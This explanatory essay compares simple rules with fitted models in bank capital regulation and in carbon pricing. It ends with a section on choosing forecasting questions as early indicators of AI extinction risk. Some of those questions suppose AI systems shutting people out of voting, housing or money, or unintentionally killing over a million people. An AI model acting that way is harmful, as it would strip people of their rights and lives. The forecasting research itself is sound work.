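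Haldane and Madouros tested both ratios on about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning that they went into resolution or needed government intervention. The failed banks entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those of the survivors, a statistically significant difference, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. In a regression that included both ratios, an extra percentage point of leverage ratio was associated with roughly 30 percent lower odds of failure, while the effect of the risk-weighted ratio was not statistically significant.

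This result is weaker evidence against complex models than the speech suggests, because it mostly compares one crude rule with another. Aikman and colleagues note that banks were still reporting their 2006 ratios under Basel I. The measure that did badly therefore used a few fixed weights for loans, although banks had been able to model their trading assets since 1996.

The ranking reversed for smaller banks. Among about 8,500 American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio alone did not. When Haldane and Madouros included both ratios in one regression, banks with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail. If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold assets with a higher average risk weight, so the result probably reflects the danger of riskier assets.

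Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. Risk weights may work better for small banks because their business is easier to model. Or the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a signal because American regulators already enforced a minimum, which encouraged banks to seek riskier assets.

De Gregorio thinks regulation also explains the main result. Banks adjust to whatever ratio has a legal minimum, which makes that ratio less useful for identifying weak banks. He thinks the leverage ratio predicted failures among the large banks mainly because most of them had no limit on it, and that the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor if regulators had limited leverage instead. The American data fit this argument, and Aikman and colleagues also found that the leverage ratio was a relatively poor predictor for the US banks in their sample of large banks. De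 Gregorio concludes that supervisors should use many indicators to predict failure, including some they don't regulate.

### A short list of questions for spotting weak banks

Aikman and colleagues used a slightly larger sample of 116 banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed, to compare eleven indicators. For each indicator they looked for the cut-off that best separated failed banks from survivors, using the score

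loss = ½ × (false alarm rate − hit rate).

The hit rate is the share of failed banks that the indicator flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that it flags. A perfect indicator scores −0.5 and a useless one scores 0.

| Indicator | Flag the bank if | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | below 4.15% | −0.20 |
| Market value of shares ÷ total assets | below 10.14% | −0.20 |
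| Wholesale funding (mostly from financial firms and markets) | above $177 billion | −0.20 |
| Retail loans ÷ retail deposits | above 1.42 | −0.17 |
| Basel I risk-weighted ratio | below 8.72% | −0.11 |
| Net stable funding ratio | below 1.02 | −0.07 |

The net stable funding ratio weights a bank's assets by how easily the bank could sell them, and its debts by how easily it could lose that funding. It did worse than the loan-to-deposit ratio.

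Aikman and colleagues then combined several indicators in a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which every answer either classifies the case or leads to the next question. Doctors have used such a tree to decide which patients with suspected heart attacks need intensive care. The one for banks has four steps:

1. If the leverage ratio is below 4.1 percent, give the bank a red flag.
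2. Otherwise, give it a red flag if its shares are worth less than 16.8 percent of its risk-weighted assets.
3. Otherwise, give it a green flag if its wholesale funding is below $177 billion.
4. Otherwise, give it a red flag if retail loans exceed 1.4 times retail deposits, and a green flag if they don't.

The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed government support, gets a red flag at the first step because its leverage ratio was 1.7 percent. Its other figures looked healthy, and a regression would have let them partly offset the low leverage ratio. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two steps. It had too much wholesale funding for a green flag at the third step, but it gets a green flag at the fourth because its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits. Wachovia failed partly because of large subprime exposures, which none of the four steps covers.

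The tree flagged 82 percent of the banks that failed but also 50 percent of the survivors. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74 percent of the failures and 35 percent of the survivors, which is better if hit and false alarm rates count equally. The tree is better if a regulator gives the hit rate at least nearly twice the weight of the false alarm rate, which is plausible when the choice is between a needless inspection and a missed bank failure. Banks may also find four indicators harder to game than one.

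These figures overstate the tree's accuracy because Aikman and colleagues chose its cut-offs using the same banks. In a stricter test, they repeatedly fitted an automatically built tree and a standard logistic regression to 70 percent of the banks and used each to predict outcomes for the rest. The regression did better with four indicators, and the tree tended to do better with three. Even in this test, however, the indicators were ones that had performed well on the full sample, and all the data came from a single crisis. Overall, the tree seems roughly as accurate as the regression and much easier to explain to a bank's directors.

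### Why a crude rule can beat a fitted model

A model that uses more information should predict better if its numbers are right. But somebody has to estimate those numbers, and Aikman and colleagues use a standard formula to explain why the estimates can make the model worse than a crude rule:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method is on average. Variance is how much its answer changes from one sample of data to another. Noise is the part that no method can predict.

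Suppose two kinds of loans lose an average of 1 percent and 3 percent a year, and a regulator assumes 2 percent for both. This assumption has a bias of one percentage point for each kind, so its squared error is 1. A bank instead estimates each average from past losses. Its estimates are unbiased, but if annual losses have a standard deviation of 4 points, an average over n independent years has a variance of 16/n, which is also its expected squared error. With five years of data this is 3.2, so the regulator's assumption is more accurate on average. The bank needs more than 16 years of data to do better.

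Now suppose the average losses are 1 percent and 11 percent, and the regulator assumes 6 percent for both. The squared bias is 25, which exceeds the bank's variance of 16 after a single year. A crude rule therefore works well when data are scarce and the things it groups together are fairly similar, but badly when those things are very different.

The best-known example of a simple rule outperforming a complex one comes from investing. Harry Markowitz developed the standard method, which chooses a mix of assets using their average returns, how much each return varies, and how the returns move together. With 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 350 numbers. Markowitz divided his own retirement savings equally. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal found in 2007 that putting an equal share in each asset usually did better than the standard method. Aikman and colleagues report that, with 25 assets,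 the optimising methods needed more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal shares.

This gives the leverage ratio only limited support. The shares an investor chooses among are often fairly similar, while a bank's government bonds and company loans may differ a great deal. A bank can also respond to a flat requirement by choosing riskier assets, whereas shares don't become riskier because an investor holds them in equal amounts.

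Haldane and Madouros found the same problem with small samples when they predicted American bank failures from five standard indicators. They fitted models to random samples of banks and tested them on about 4,300 others, repeating this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, of which only about five failed on average, the five-indicator model did worse than each of its indicators alone and worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. Even with 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

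Aikman and colleagues tested the capital rules on simulated loan losses. They drew ten-year blocks from the default records of American and other companies between 1920 and 2011 and joined them into 100 artificial histories of 100,000 years each. They applied three rules for setting capital to a bank with a typical portfolio of company loans: Basel I's single risk weight, Basel II's fixed weights for each credit rating, and a requirement modelled from default rates over the previous five years.

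Under the modelled rule, losses exceeded the bank's capital in about 1 percent of years, ten times the rate the formula was supposed to allow. This never happened under either simple rule. The bank using the model held only about two thirds as much capital, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the fixed weights for each rating still did better after Aikman and colleagues scaled them down to require the same average capital as the model.

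The modelled rule failed because its loss estimates left out older crises. Suppose a group of loans loses 1 percent in most years and 11 percent in an occasional bad one. After five quiet years, the bank expects to lose 1 percent a year. After a bad year, it expects annual losses of 3 percent for the next five years, until the bad year drops out of its data. The bank therefore holds the least capital after a long calm, when its recent data include no bad years.

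The model did better on the riskiest loans, those rated CCC to C. Losses exceeded capital in 6 percent of years under the modelled rule, 19 percent under the fixed ratings weights and 30 percent under Basel I, although the modelled rule also required two to three times as much capital. These loans default so much more often than others that treating them like ordinary company loans introduces a large bias.

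Aikman and colleagues used five years of data, the shortest period the rules allow, and removed a minimum default estimate that banks must use in practice. Both choices made the model look worse. With about 20 years of data, the model met the intended failure rate. Setting a floor on the estimated default rate at half its historical average also worked well. Losses on loans rated B or better then never exceeded capital, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the fixed ratings weights.

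The simulations leave out how banks respond to the rules, so they can't show which rule would work best in practice. They also deal with estimation error more than omitted effects. A leverage ratio takes no more account of bank runs or contagion than a risk weight does. It protects against them only by requiring some capital whatever the model implies, and that capital can absorb losses from causes nobody modelled.

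### When the simple rule is wrong

Noss and Murphy, in *The Dog and the Boomerang*, defend complexity with an example from derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A bank may hold thousands of them, some gaining when rates rise and others losing, so that most of the risk cancels out. In 2012 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, tried to set capital for such portfolios as a fixed percentage of the contracts' total face value. This ignored most of the offsetting risk and imposed very high capital requirements on portfolios that had never had a serious loss. It could also have discouraged banks from trading through clearing houses.

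A simple rule can also require too little capital. Suppose a bank gains £10 million for each percentage point that the two-year interest rate rises, and loses £10 million for each point that the three-year rate rises. If a rule offsets all gains against all losses, the measured risk is zero, because this calculation treats the two rates as always moving by the same amount. But if the three-year rate rises by 0.3 points and the two-year rate stays the same, the bank loses £3 million. The rules that replaced the fixed percentage sort contracts into three maturity bands and allow gains in one band to offset only part of the losses in another.

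This is a good argument against simplicity for its own sake, but it doesn't justify rules with millions of estimated parameters. Noss and Murphy themselves want rules that capture the main features of a risk with few enough parameters to calibrate.

A flat leverage ratio can also encourage banks to take more risk. As the US banking agencies explain in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), a bank whose capital requirement is set by the leverage ratio can replace a safe asset with a riskier, higher-yielding one without needing more capital. It also has less reason to trade US government bonds, which are low-risk but earn little. Aikman and colleagues accept that banks will game simple rules, but argue that banks also game complex ones, and that regulators find this harder to notice.

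### The leverage ratio as a backstop

Basel III combines the two measures. With the minimums used earlier, a bank needs whichever is larger:

required capital = max(8% × weighted assets, 3% × total assets)

The leverage ratio determines the capital requirement whenever the average risk weight is below 3/8, or 37.5 percent. In the invented balance sheet, the average is 45 percent under Basel I, so the risk weights determine the requirement. Under the bank's own model, the average is 19.5 percent, so the leverage ratio determines it instead. The average could be this low because the bank's assets are unusually safe or because its model underestimates their risk, and the leverage ratio can't be used to tell which.

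Haldane and Madouros thought the 3 percent leverage ratio backstop was too low. For the largest banks, a minimum of about 4 percent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and guarding against failure in the crisis would have required more than 7 percent. They argued that the leverage ratio should be at least as important as risk weights for these banks.

US banking agencies approved a lower leverage ratio standard for the largest American banking groups on 25 November 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025). Under the rule adopted in 2014, these groups needed a ratio of more than 5 percent to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and their insured banking subsidiaries needed 6 percent to count as well capitalised. The new standard keeps the 3 percent minimum but replaces the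 fixed amount required above it with half of a surcharge that each group already faces because of its importance to the financial system. For subsidiaries, this extra amount is capped at 1 percentage point, so they need no more than 4 percent.

The rule took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt it from January. American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* reports that the rule reduces required capital by less than 2 percent for the groups as a whole but by 28 percent for some subsidiaries. Two of the seven Federal Reserve governors who voted opposed it. The agencies want the leverage ratio to be a backstop that seldom determines a bank's requirement, but they accept that risk-based measures alone have sometimes left banks with too little capital.

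Small American banks can choose to meet a leverage ratio instead of risk-weighted requirements. Regulators lowered the minimum ratio for this option from 9 to 8 percent, effective 1 July 2026, according to RegAlert's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026). The United States uses the leverage ratio as the main test for some small banks and as a backstop for the largest, although Haldane and Madouros found that it predicted failure better among large banks. The much higher minimum for small banks may make up for the ratio's weaker ability to predict their failure.

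The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut its benchmark for the banking system's capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets in December 2025. Addleshaw Goddard's *Bank Of England Published Financial Stability Report And Assessment Of Bank Capital* (2026) notes that the committee kept 2 percentage points to cover gaps in risk measurement. This margin has a stated purpose, unlike the nuclear margins that came from rounding.

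In July 2026 the committee proposed easing the leverage ratio as well. The proposal would remove one of the buffers that banks must hold above the minimum and let them use more of the other buffers in a crisis. Zawya's *Bank of England sets out plan to ease bank leverage rules* gives the estimated reduction as 0.2 percentage points, from a requirement of slightly more than 3 percent. Like the American change, this would leave the Basel III minimum in place.

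In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the committee gives correcting unintended consequences as one reason for relaxing the leverage rules. The leverage ratio had become the main constraint on three of Britain's seven major banks, although regulators had meant it as a backstop. But when risk weights fall, the ratio will constrain more banks even if their assets are no safer. Before relaxing it for this reason, regulators need evidence from outside the models that the lower weights are justified. Some committee members had a different worry, that the change would encourage more borrowing in financial markets and make those markets less resilient.

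## Carbon prices set by an emissions target

Bank regulators kept their risk models and added a simpler limit. Some governments have gone further in climate policy. They now price emissions by working backwards from a limit on emissions, instead of estimating the harm that emissions do.

Governments need a carbon price because many public decisions affect emissions. Suppose a programme to insulate schools would cost $8 million after fuel savings and prevent 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or $80 per tonne. Whether that is good value depends on what avoiding a tonne is worth. The target outcome is the harm from climate change, but most of that harm will occur decades or centuries after the decision.

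Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) compare two ways to set a carbon price. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage caused by one more tonne of emissions, and so estimates the benefit of avoiding that tonne. A target-consistent price is the cost of cutting one more tonne on the cheapest path to a chosen target. Because this cost is a different quantity from the benefit, the two prices can differ widely.

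### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

Analysts usually estimate the social cost of carbon with an integrated assessment model, which joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The model projects emissions and converts them into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, then into warming. A damage function gives the share of economic output lost at each level of warming. The model then discounts future losses, counting them for less the later they occur, and sums them into a present value. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the last step, in which analysts add one tonne of emissions, run the model again, and take the difference between the two present values.

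A rough version fits on the back of an envelope. van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren (2021), in *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, use a central estimate of 0.62°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. DICE, a leading model by the economist William Nordhaus, puts the damage at roughly 0.236 percent of world output times the square of the warming, according to Pezzey (2018), in *High unknowability of climate damage valuation means the social cost of carbon*. Suppose that world output stays at $100 trillion a year and warming stays at 2°C. One more tonne then costs the world a little under 60 cents a year for ever. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that stream of losses is worth just under $20 today, and at 1.5 percent just under $40. (In a full model, output and warming both grow, which raises the figure.)

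The optimal carbon price is found by comparing this damage with the cost of cutting emissions. If avoiding the next tonne costs $15 and the tonne would do $20 of damage, avoiding it is worthwhile. As the cheapest cuts are used up, the cost of avoiding another tonne rises, and the optimal price is the level at which that cost equals the damage. The model therefore calculates how much warming is optimal instead of starting from a temperature target. In the 2016 version of DICE, optimal warming peaks at 4.1°C because the model assumes that this much warming would cost only 4 percent of world output. Pezzey reports that climate scientists typically react to such projections with disbelief.

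The United States has relied on this method more than most countries have. In 2008 a federal court ruled that fuel economy standards must account for the benefits of lower emissions, and from 2009 a working group of government agencies produced official values by averaging the results of three models. Aldy and colleagues counted 60 federal regulatory analyses that used such estimates between 2008 and 2019. The main value in 2021 was $51 a tonne, within a range of $14 to $152. The school programme, at $80 a tonne, would fail at the main value and pass at the highest.

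### What the models leave out or simplify

Pezzey changed three assumptions in DICE and recalculated the carbon price for 2015. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

| Change to DICE | Price per tonne |
|---|---|
| None | $29 |
| Climate sensitivity of 4.5°C instead of 3.1°C | $44 |
| Steeper damage function | $156 |
| Lower discounting | $263 |
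| All three changes | $5,929 |

Each alternative comes from published work by well-known researchers, yet together they multiply the price by about 200. Climate sensitivity is a doubtful parameter, and better measurement may narrow it. Discounting is partly an ethical choice about how much future people count. The damage function is harder to deal with, because the evidence that would settle it does not exist yet. The two functions in the table give these losses of output:

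| Warming | Standard function | Steeper function |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.24% | 0.25% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 14% |
| 4°C | 3.6% | 50% |

The functions are nearly identical at 1°C, so we can't tell which is right from records of the first degree of warming. Some economists estimate damage from the effects of past weather on local economies. Pezzey objects that they are extrapolating far beyond their data, since the global average temperature varied by only about 0.3°C from year to year between 1950 and 2010. People who build steeper functions have the same problem. Pezzey quotes a 2010 paper in which Frank Ackerman, Elizabeth Stanton and Ramon Bueno admit that they chose their range of damage exponents "purely for comparability with guesses made by other analysts."

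The models also omit some effects altogether. Many leave out tipping points, where a small rise in temperature causes a large and often irreversible change, such as the dieback of the Amazon forest. In *Carbon values literature review*, a study for the British government, Evans, Knoedler-Thoma and colleagues (2021) report that adding several tipping points raised one estimate of the social cost of carbon by almost 50 percent. But Nordhaus found that adding the melting of the Greenland ice sheet makes little difference, because the damage comes so late that discounting removes most of it. Evans and colleagues also cite a 2017 commission on carbon prices, which listed loss of species, violent conflict and large migrations among the harms that many models leave out. The commission concluded that past estimates were probably far too low.

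Even the climate part of these models has serious errors. Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, added a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon to economists' models and to 256 climate science models. Warming peaked about ten years after the pulse in the climate science models, but took 180 years to peak in the 2016 version of DICE. Most of the economists' models also didn't account for oceans and plants absorbing less carbon dioxide as they warm and accumulate carbon.

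Dietz and colleagues measured how these errors affect the price by attaching different climate models to the economic part of DICE. Delaying peak warming to 112 years lowered the optimal price in 2020 from $27 to $18. Adding the weakening of carbon absorption by oceans and plants raised the price from $27 to $30 in 2020, and from $198 to $242 in 2100.

Both errors lower the price, but DICE also projects too much long-run warming, which raises the price by more than the other two errors lower it. As a result, DICE gave a price of $37, against $30 for the corrected model. Fixing only the delay would have raised DICE's price further above the corrected figure. Most of the omissions that critics list point towards a higher price, but an evaluator can't safely assume that fixing one known flaw brings an estimate closer to the truth.

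Two contributors to the article in Issues in Science and Technology led the development of an early integrated assessment model in the 1990s. They stopped after a decade, partly because the model could produce almost any outcome once they included uncertainty about its structure. They still think such models give useful qualitative insights, but not numbers on which to base policy.

### Working backwards from a target

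The target-based method has four steps:

1. Choose a limit on warming, or a date by which net emissions must reach zero.
2. If the limit is a temperature, estimate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before reaching it.
3. Find the cheapest set of cuts that keeps emissions within the limit, year by year.
4. Take the cost of the most expensive cut in that set as the price for the year, and approve other projects that cut emissions for less.

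Suppose a country has to cut emissions by 100 million tonnes a year. It can cut 40 million by improving factories at $20 a tonne, 40 million by building wind farms at $60, and 40 million by replacing boilers at $110. The cheapest plan uses all of the first two and half of the third, so the carbon price is $110. The school programme costs $80 a tonne and passes, because it costs less than the boiler replacements it would displace. The calculation can't determine which target is right, and with a target of 80 million tonnes the price would be $60 and the programme would fail.

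The method replaces an optimisation with a constraint, so analysts can calculate the price without a damage function and without putting a value on lost species or on deaths in the next century. They still have to forecast costs, but only over a few decades and mostly for technologies that are already partly understood.

Britain adopted this approach in 2009 for the parts of its economy outside the European carbon market, and used market prices for the rest. A 2008 law already required it to cut emissions by 80 percent by 2050. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Britain no longer needed damage estimates to justify its climate policies once it had such targets. Britain later tightened the target to net zero, and in 2021 Evans and colleagues reviewed the approach and recommended keeping it.

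France set its carbon values in 2019 using five models and a target of net zero by 2050. The values rise from €87 a tonne in 2020 to €250 in 2030 and €775 in 2050. A 2008 French estimate had put the 2030 value at €100. Evans and colleagues attribute the increase to the shrinking amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit. The government's adoption of a stricter target would not have changed a social cost of carbon, because a country's target does not alter the damage a tonne does.

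The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz are the best-known advocates of the method. Their 2022 paper with colleagues, *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, compares several figures for 2030. The American social cost of carbon was $62. The commission Stern and Stiglitz led in 2017 had recommended $50 to $100, alongside other policies, to keep warming well below 2°C. Noah Kaufman and co-authors estimated $77 to $124 for a path to net zero by 2050. Stern and colleagues conclude that the American figure was too low to meet the country's own goal, and that $100 should now count as a minimum.

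### How uncertain the target-based price is

Evans and colleagues argue that target-based prices vary less between studies than damage-based ones because they need fewer assumptions. Aldy and colleagues argue the opposite. They cite a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in which the prices needed to limit warming to 1.5°C range from $135 to $5,500 a tonne. They add that published prices for 2°C vary more than the results of the American government's simulations of the social cost of carbon.

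That second comparison is unfair to the target-based method. The American simulations used three chosen models and a few chosen discount rates, so their spread leaves out much of the disagreement that Pezzey's first table shows. But the IPCC range is still wide enough to be a problem by itself. Much of it comes from assumptions about technology. Many models reach strict targets only if power stations burn plants on a vast scale and bury the carbon dioxide, which nobody has yet done at close to that scale. If that technology fails, the remaining cuts cost far more.

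Analysts can also lower the price by assuming helpful policies. When Britain calculated its price for the 80 percent target, it assumed it could buy emission cuts from other countries after 2030. This assumption reduced the price substantially, and Aldy and colleagues point out that it also made the approach easier to accept politically.

When the target is a temperature, the carbon price also depends on the climate model. Dietz and colleagues calculated the cheapest path to 2°C with the same economy but different climate models. The price in 2020 ranged from $13 to $143, while the optimal price ranged from $11 to $57. In one further model, the 2°C target was impossible to meet. A temperature limit removes the need for a damage function but makes the price more sensitive to errors in estimating how much carbon dioxide the limit allows. An emissions target keeps those errors out of the price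 calculation, though whoever sets the target still has to estimate how much warming it allows.

Evans and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the carbon price, because a price based on median estimates of future costs will be too low to meet the target about half the time. They would assume slow technological progress, set a price high enough to meet the target with high confidence, and revise it often. The margin would make missing the target less likely, but it would not help if the target were too weak.

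### Both methods in one model

Van der Wijst and colleagues built a model that can run either method, which let them measure how leaving out damage changes the carbon price. They tested 405 combinations of assumptions about economic growth, damage, the climate's response, the cost of cutting emissions, and discounting.

The researchers fixed total emissions at 1,344 billion tonnes, which gives a 67 percent chance of keeping warming to 2°C. They then calculated the best path twice, once counting only the cost of cutting emissions and once also counting damage along the way. With a middling damage function, including damage raised the initial carbon price by 32 percent if cuts were expensive and by 282 percent if they were cheap.

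Including damage changes the carbon price even when total emissions are fixed, because the total doesn't determine when the cuts happen. A planner who counts only the costs of cutting emissions delays the cuts, since later costs are discounted and future people will probably be richer. The delay makes the world warmer in the meantime, and the planner hasn't counted the harm from that warming. When cuts are cheap, the price without damage is low, so the omitted harm is large relative to it. A target-based price can therefore be too low in the early years even if everyone agrees on the target.

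The second experiment removed the limit and used the model to find the optimal temperature. Differences between damage functions accounted for 58 percent of the variation in optimal warming in 2100, discounting for 15 percent and the cost of cutting emissions for 14 percent. These shares depend on the ranges van der Wijst and colleagues chose and on the equal weight they gave the three damage functions.

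The two methods also differ in what makes the price uncertain. With a fixed limit on emissions, the cost of cutting them was by far the largest source of variation in the price. Without a limit, that cost explained about 10 percent of the variation, and the damage function explained 45 to 60 percent. Adopting a target therefore makes the price depend less on uncertain damage and more on uncertain costs. This is probably an improvement, since governments will learn what wind farms and batteries cost long before they learn what 4°C of warming does.

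The model can also be used to check whether the 2°C target is worth meeting. The damage avoided exceeded the cost in 95 percent of the combinations with the middle or high damage function, but in only 40 percent with the DICE damage function. Whether the target is justified therefore depends mainly on the choice of damage function, even though setting a target was supposed to let governments do without one.

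### Who justifies the target

This is the main weakness of the method, and its supporters acknowledge it. Evans and colleagues quote the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as saying that uncertainty about the benefits remains but is "partly subsumed in the decision to set a particular target." They accept that the method assumes a sound target and is unsuitable for a country whose target is too weak.

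Aldy and colleagues think this is a reason to keep the social cost of carbon. A target-based price reflects the cost of meeting a goal but not the benefits, so it hides the trade-off that voters and officials ought to see. It also depends on a political decision that the next government can reverse. The first Trump administration had no emissions target, so its target-based price would have been zero. Aldy and colleagues add that each country using the method considers only its own goal, whereas a social cost of carbon counts damage everywhere and could lead to the cheapest emissions cuts worldwide if all countries used it.

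Stern and colleagues reply that governments did weigh costs against benefits when they agreed on a limit of 1.5 to 2°C. Governments knew what the models recommended, and judged that warming beyond the limit carried unacceptable risks which the world could avoid at an acceptable cost. Pezzey answers that nobody can prove either kind of price optimal, and that the social cost of carbon only appears optimal. A poor damage function also hides the trade-off, because an official who reads "$51 a tonne" can't see that the figure depends on a guess about losses at 4°C.

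Pezzey's reply seems right about what the number conceals, but it doesn't show that the target has a better basis. People can understand and argue about a limit of 2°C without knowing what an exponent in a damage function does, but they may stop asking whether the limit is right. Using a target to set prices therefore makes sense only if somebody keeps estimating damage separately and uses the results to review the target.

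The political objection applies to both methods. The first Trump administration cut the American social cost of carbon for 2030 to $8, mainly by leaving out damage in other countries. The Biden administration restored the earlier approach in 2021, and Aldy and colleagues hoped that regular peer review would make the estimate harder to undercut. In January 2025, Trump used Executive Order 14154 to disband the working group, withdraw its estimates and tell the Environmental Protection Agency to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal decisions.

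American law is another obstacle to a purely target-based price. Since 1981, presidents of both parties have required agencies to compare the costs of major regulations with their benefits, and such a price doesn't measure benefits. As a compromise, Stern and colleagues suggest keeping the integrated assessment model but capping greenhouse gases at the level that matches the temperature goal. The model then calculates the best path within that limit.

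This makes the target a backstop, like the leverage ratio in banking. If the damage function is too mild, the limit forces deeper cuts and a higher price. If the function is steep enough, emissions in the model fall further than the limit requires, so the limit has no effect. This sometimes happened when van der Wijst and colleagues used their highest damage function. The compromise also includes the damage along the way, which a price based only on costs leaves out. Stern and colleagues concede that it does not fix the model's other flaws, and governments would still have to justify the limit.

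## Forecasting questions chosen as early indicators

Economists can check their climate models against warming and damage that have already happened, but forecasters who estimate the chance that AI will drive humanity to extinction by 2100 have no such record. They usually find out who is accurate by scoring forecasts against events, but they could not score these forecasts before 2100, and nobody would be left to score them after an extinction. Survival would be only weak evidence about who was more accurate, just as decades without a meltdown are weak evidence about the risk of one. It would favour a forecast of 0.25 percent over one of 17 percent by a factor of only 1.2.

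*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the problem as slow feedback on accuracy and a shortage of good proxies. One response is to find questions that will be resolved sooner and whose answers should change the long-term forecast. The answer to such a question is the proxy metric, and the forecaster's beliefs about how it relates to extinction are the risk model. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed a method for finding these questions and tried it on AI.

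### From an interview to a conditional tree

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. The interviewer asked for the probability of extinction, meaning that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees then suggested events that could happen by an early date such as 2030, were at least 10 percent likely, and would raise this probability a lot. They chose the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and has a forecast of extinction at the end of every path.

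Interviews with experts produced 75 forecasting questions. One expert suggested a "warning shot" in which AI systems prevent many people from controlling their own lives. People could disagree about whether that had happened, so a team of question writers added thresholds. Their version resolves "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country stop at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election by 2030.

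### Ranking questions by value of information

A question's value of information is how much its answer should change a forecast, averaged over the possible answers. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and can follow one of two questions.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 20% | 50% |
| Forecast after "yes" | 30% | 12% |
| Forecast after "no" | 5% | 8% |

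One simple measure is the expected squared change in the forecast:

A: 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.010

B: 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.10)² + 0.5 × (0.08 − 0.10)² = 0.0004

A is therefore 25 times as informative as B, even though its answer is easier to guess in advance.

The changes must be squared because they would otherwise cancel out. For A, a 20 percent chance of rising 20 points balances an 80 percent chance of falling 5 points. If they didn't balance, the forecaster would already expect her forecast to rise or fall, so she should revise it now. This also limits the conditional forecasts she can give. If she thought "yes" was 50 percent likely, she couldn't keep 30 percent as her forecast after "yes", because that possibility alone would make the catastrophe 15 percent likely, which is above her current forecast of 10 percent. McCaslin and colleagues report that many of their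 forecasters initially gave inconsistent answers of this kind, which the survey prompted them to revise.

The study used a different measure, the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a forecast p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a forecast is 1 bit at 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 or 100 percent. A forecast of 10 percent has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Learning the answer to question A would reduce that entropy by 0.064 bits on average, or 14 percent, and learning the answer to B would reduce it by 0.7 percent, so A is about 20 times as informative on this measure. McCaslin and colleagues report the percentage reduction rather than bits, which lets them compare people who start from very different forecasts.

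### Comparison with questions from forecasting platforms

Eight superforecasters gave detailed forecasts on 13 of the 75 questions, and seven or eight of them did the same for ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. On average, they put the probability of extinction at about 0.25 percent. The table lists the three best questions from the interviews and the two best from the platforms.

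| Question | Source | Deadline | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the global response has not noticeably reduced the risk | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, money, housing or similar | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
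| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 2027 | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a particular formal version of the Turing test | Platforms | 2030 | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = 0.025). For later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

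The comparison somewhat favours the interviews. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that people who write questions for the platforms mostly aren't trying to find indicators of extinction. Several of the 13 questions also made the shortlist because the same superforecasters had rated them highly in a quick first round, whereas the platform questions were chosen mainly for their popularity.

The individual scores are also fragile. One superforecaster put the chance of a "yes" on the question about shutting people out at only 0.5 percent, but said a "yes" would raise the forecast of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. Learning the answer would remove 25 percent of this person's uncertainty. The other seven averaged about 0.5 percent, so one person's answer accounts for most of the 3.55 percent in the table. The scores also depend on the formula; with the squared change instead, that person's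 score would be about 5 percent of the maximum. None of the differences between individual questions' averages was statistically significant.

### Pathways missing from the forecaster's model

These scores measure how informative a question seems to someone who may have an incomplete picture of the risk. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example also considers question C, about an early sign of a route to catastrophe that she has never thought of. She gives "yes" a 20 percent chance but sees no connection with the catastrophe, so her forecast would stay at 10 percent after either answer, and C scores zero. But suppose the true risk is 40 percent after "yes" and 10 percent after "no". The overall risk is 16 percent, and the expected squared change is 0.0144, which makes C more informative than A.

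She may never see question C, because someone has to think of the route before anyone can write a question about it. Asking only about events that are at least 10 percent likely also excludes some unlikely but alarming early signs.

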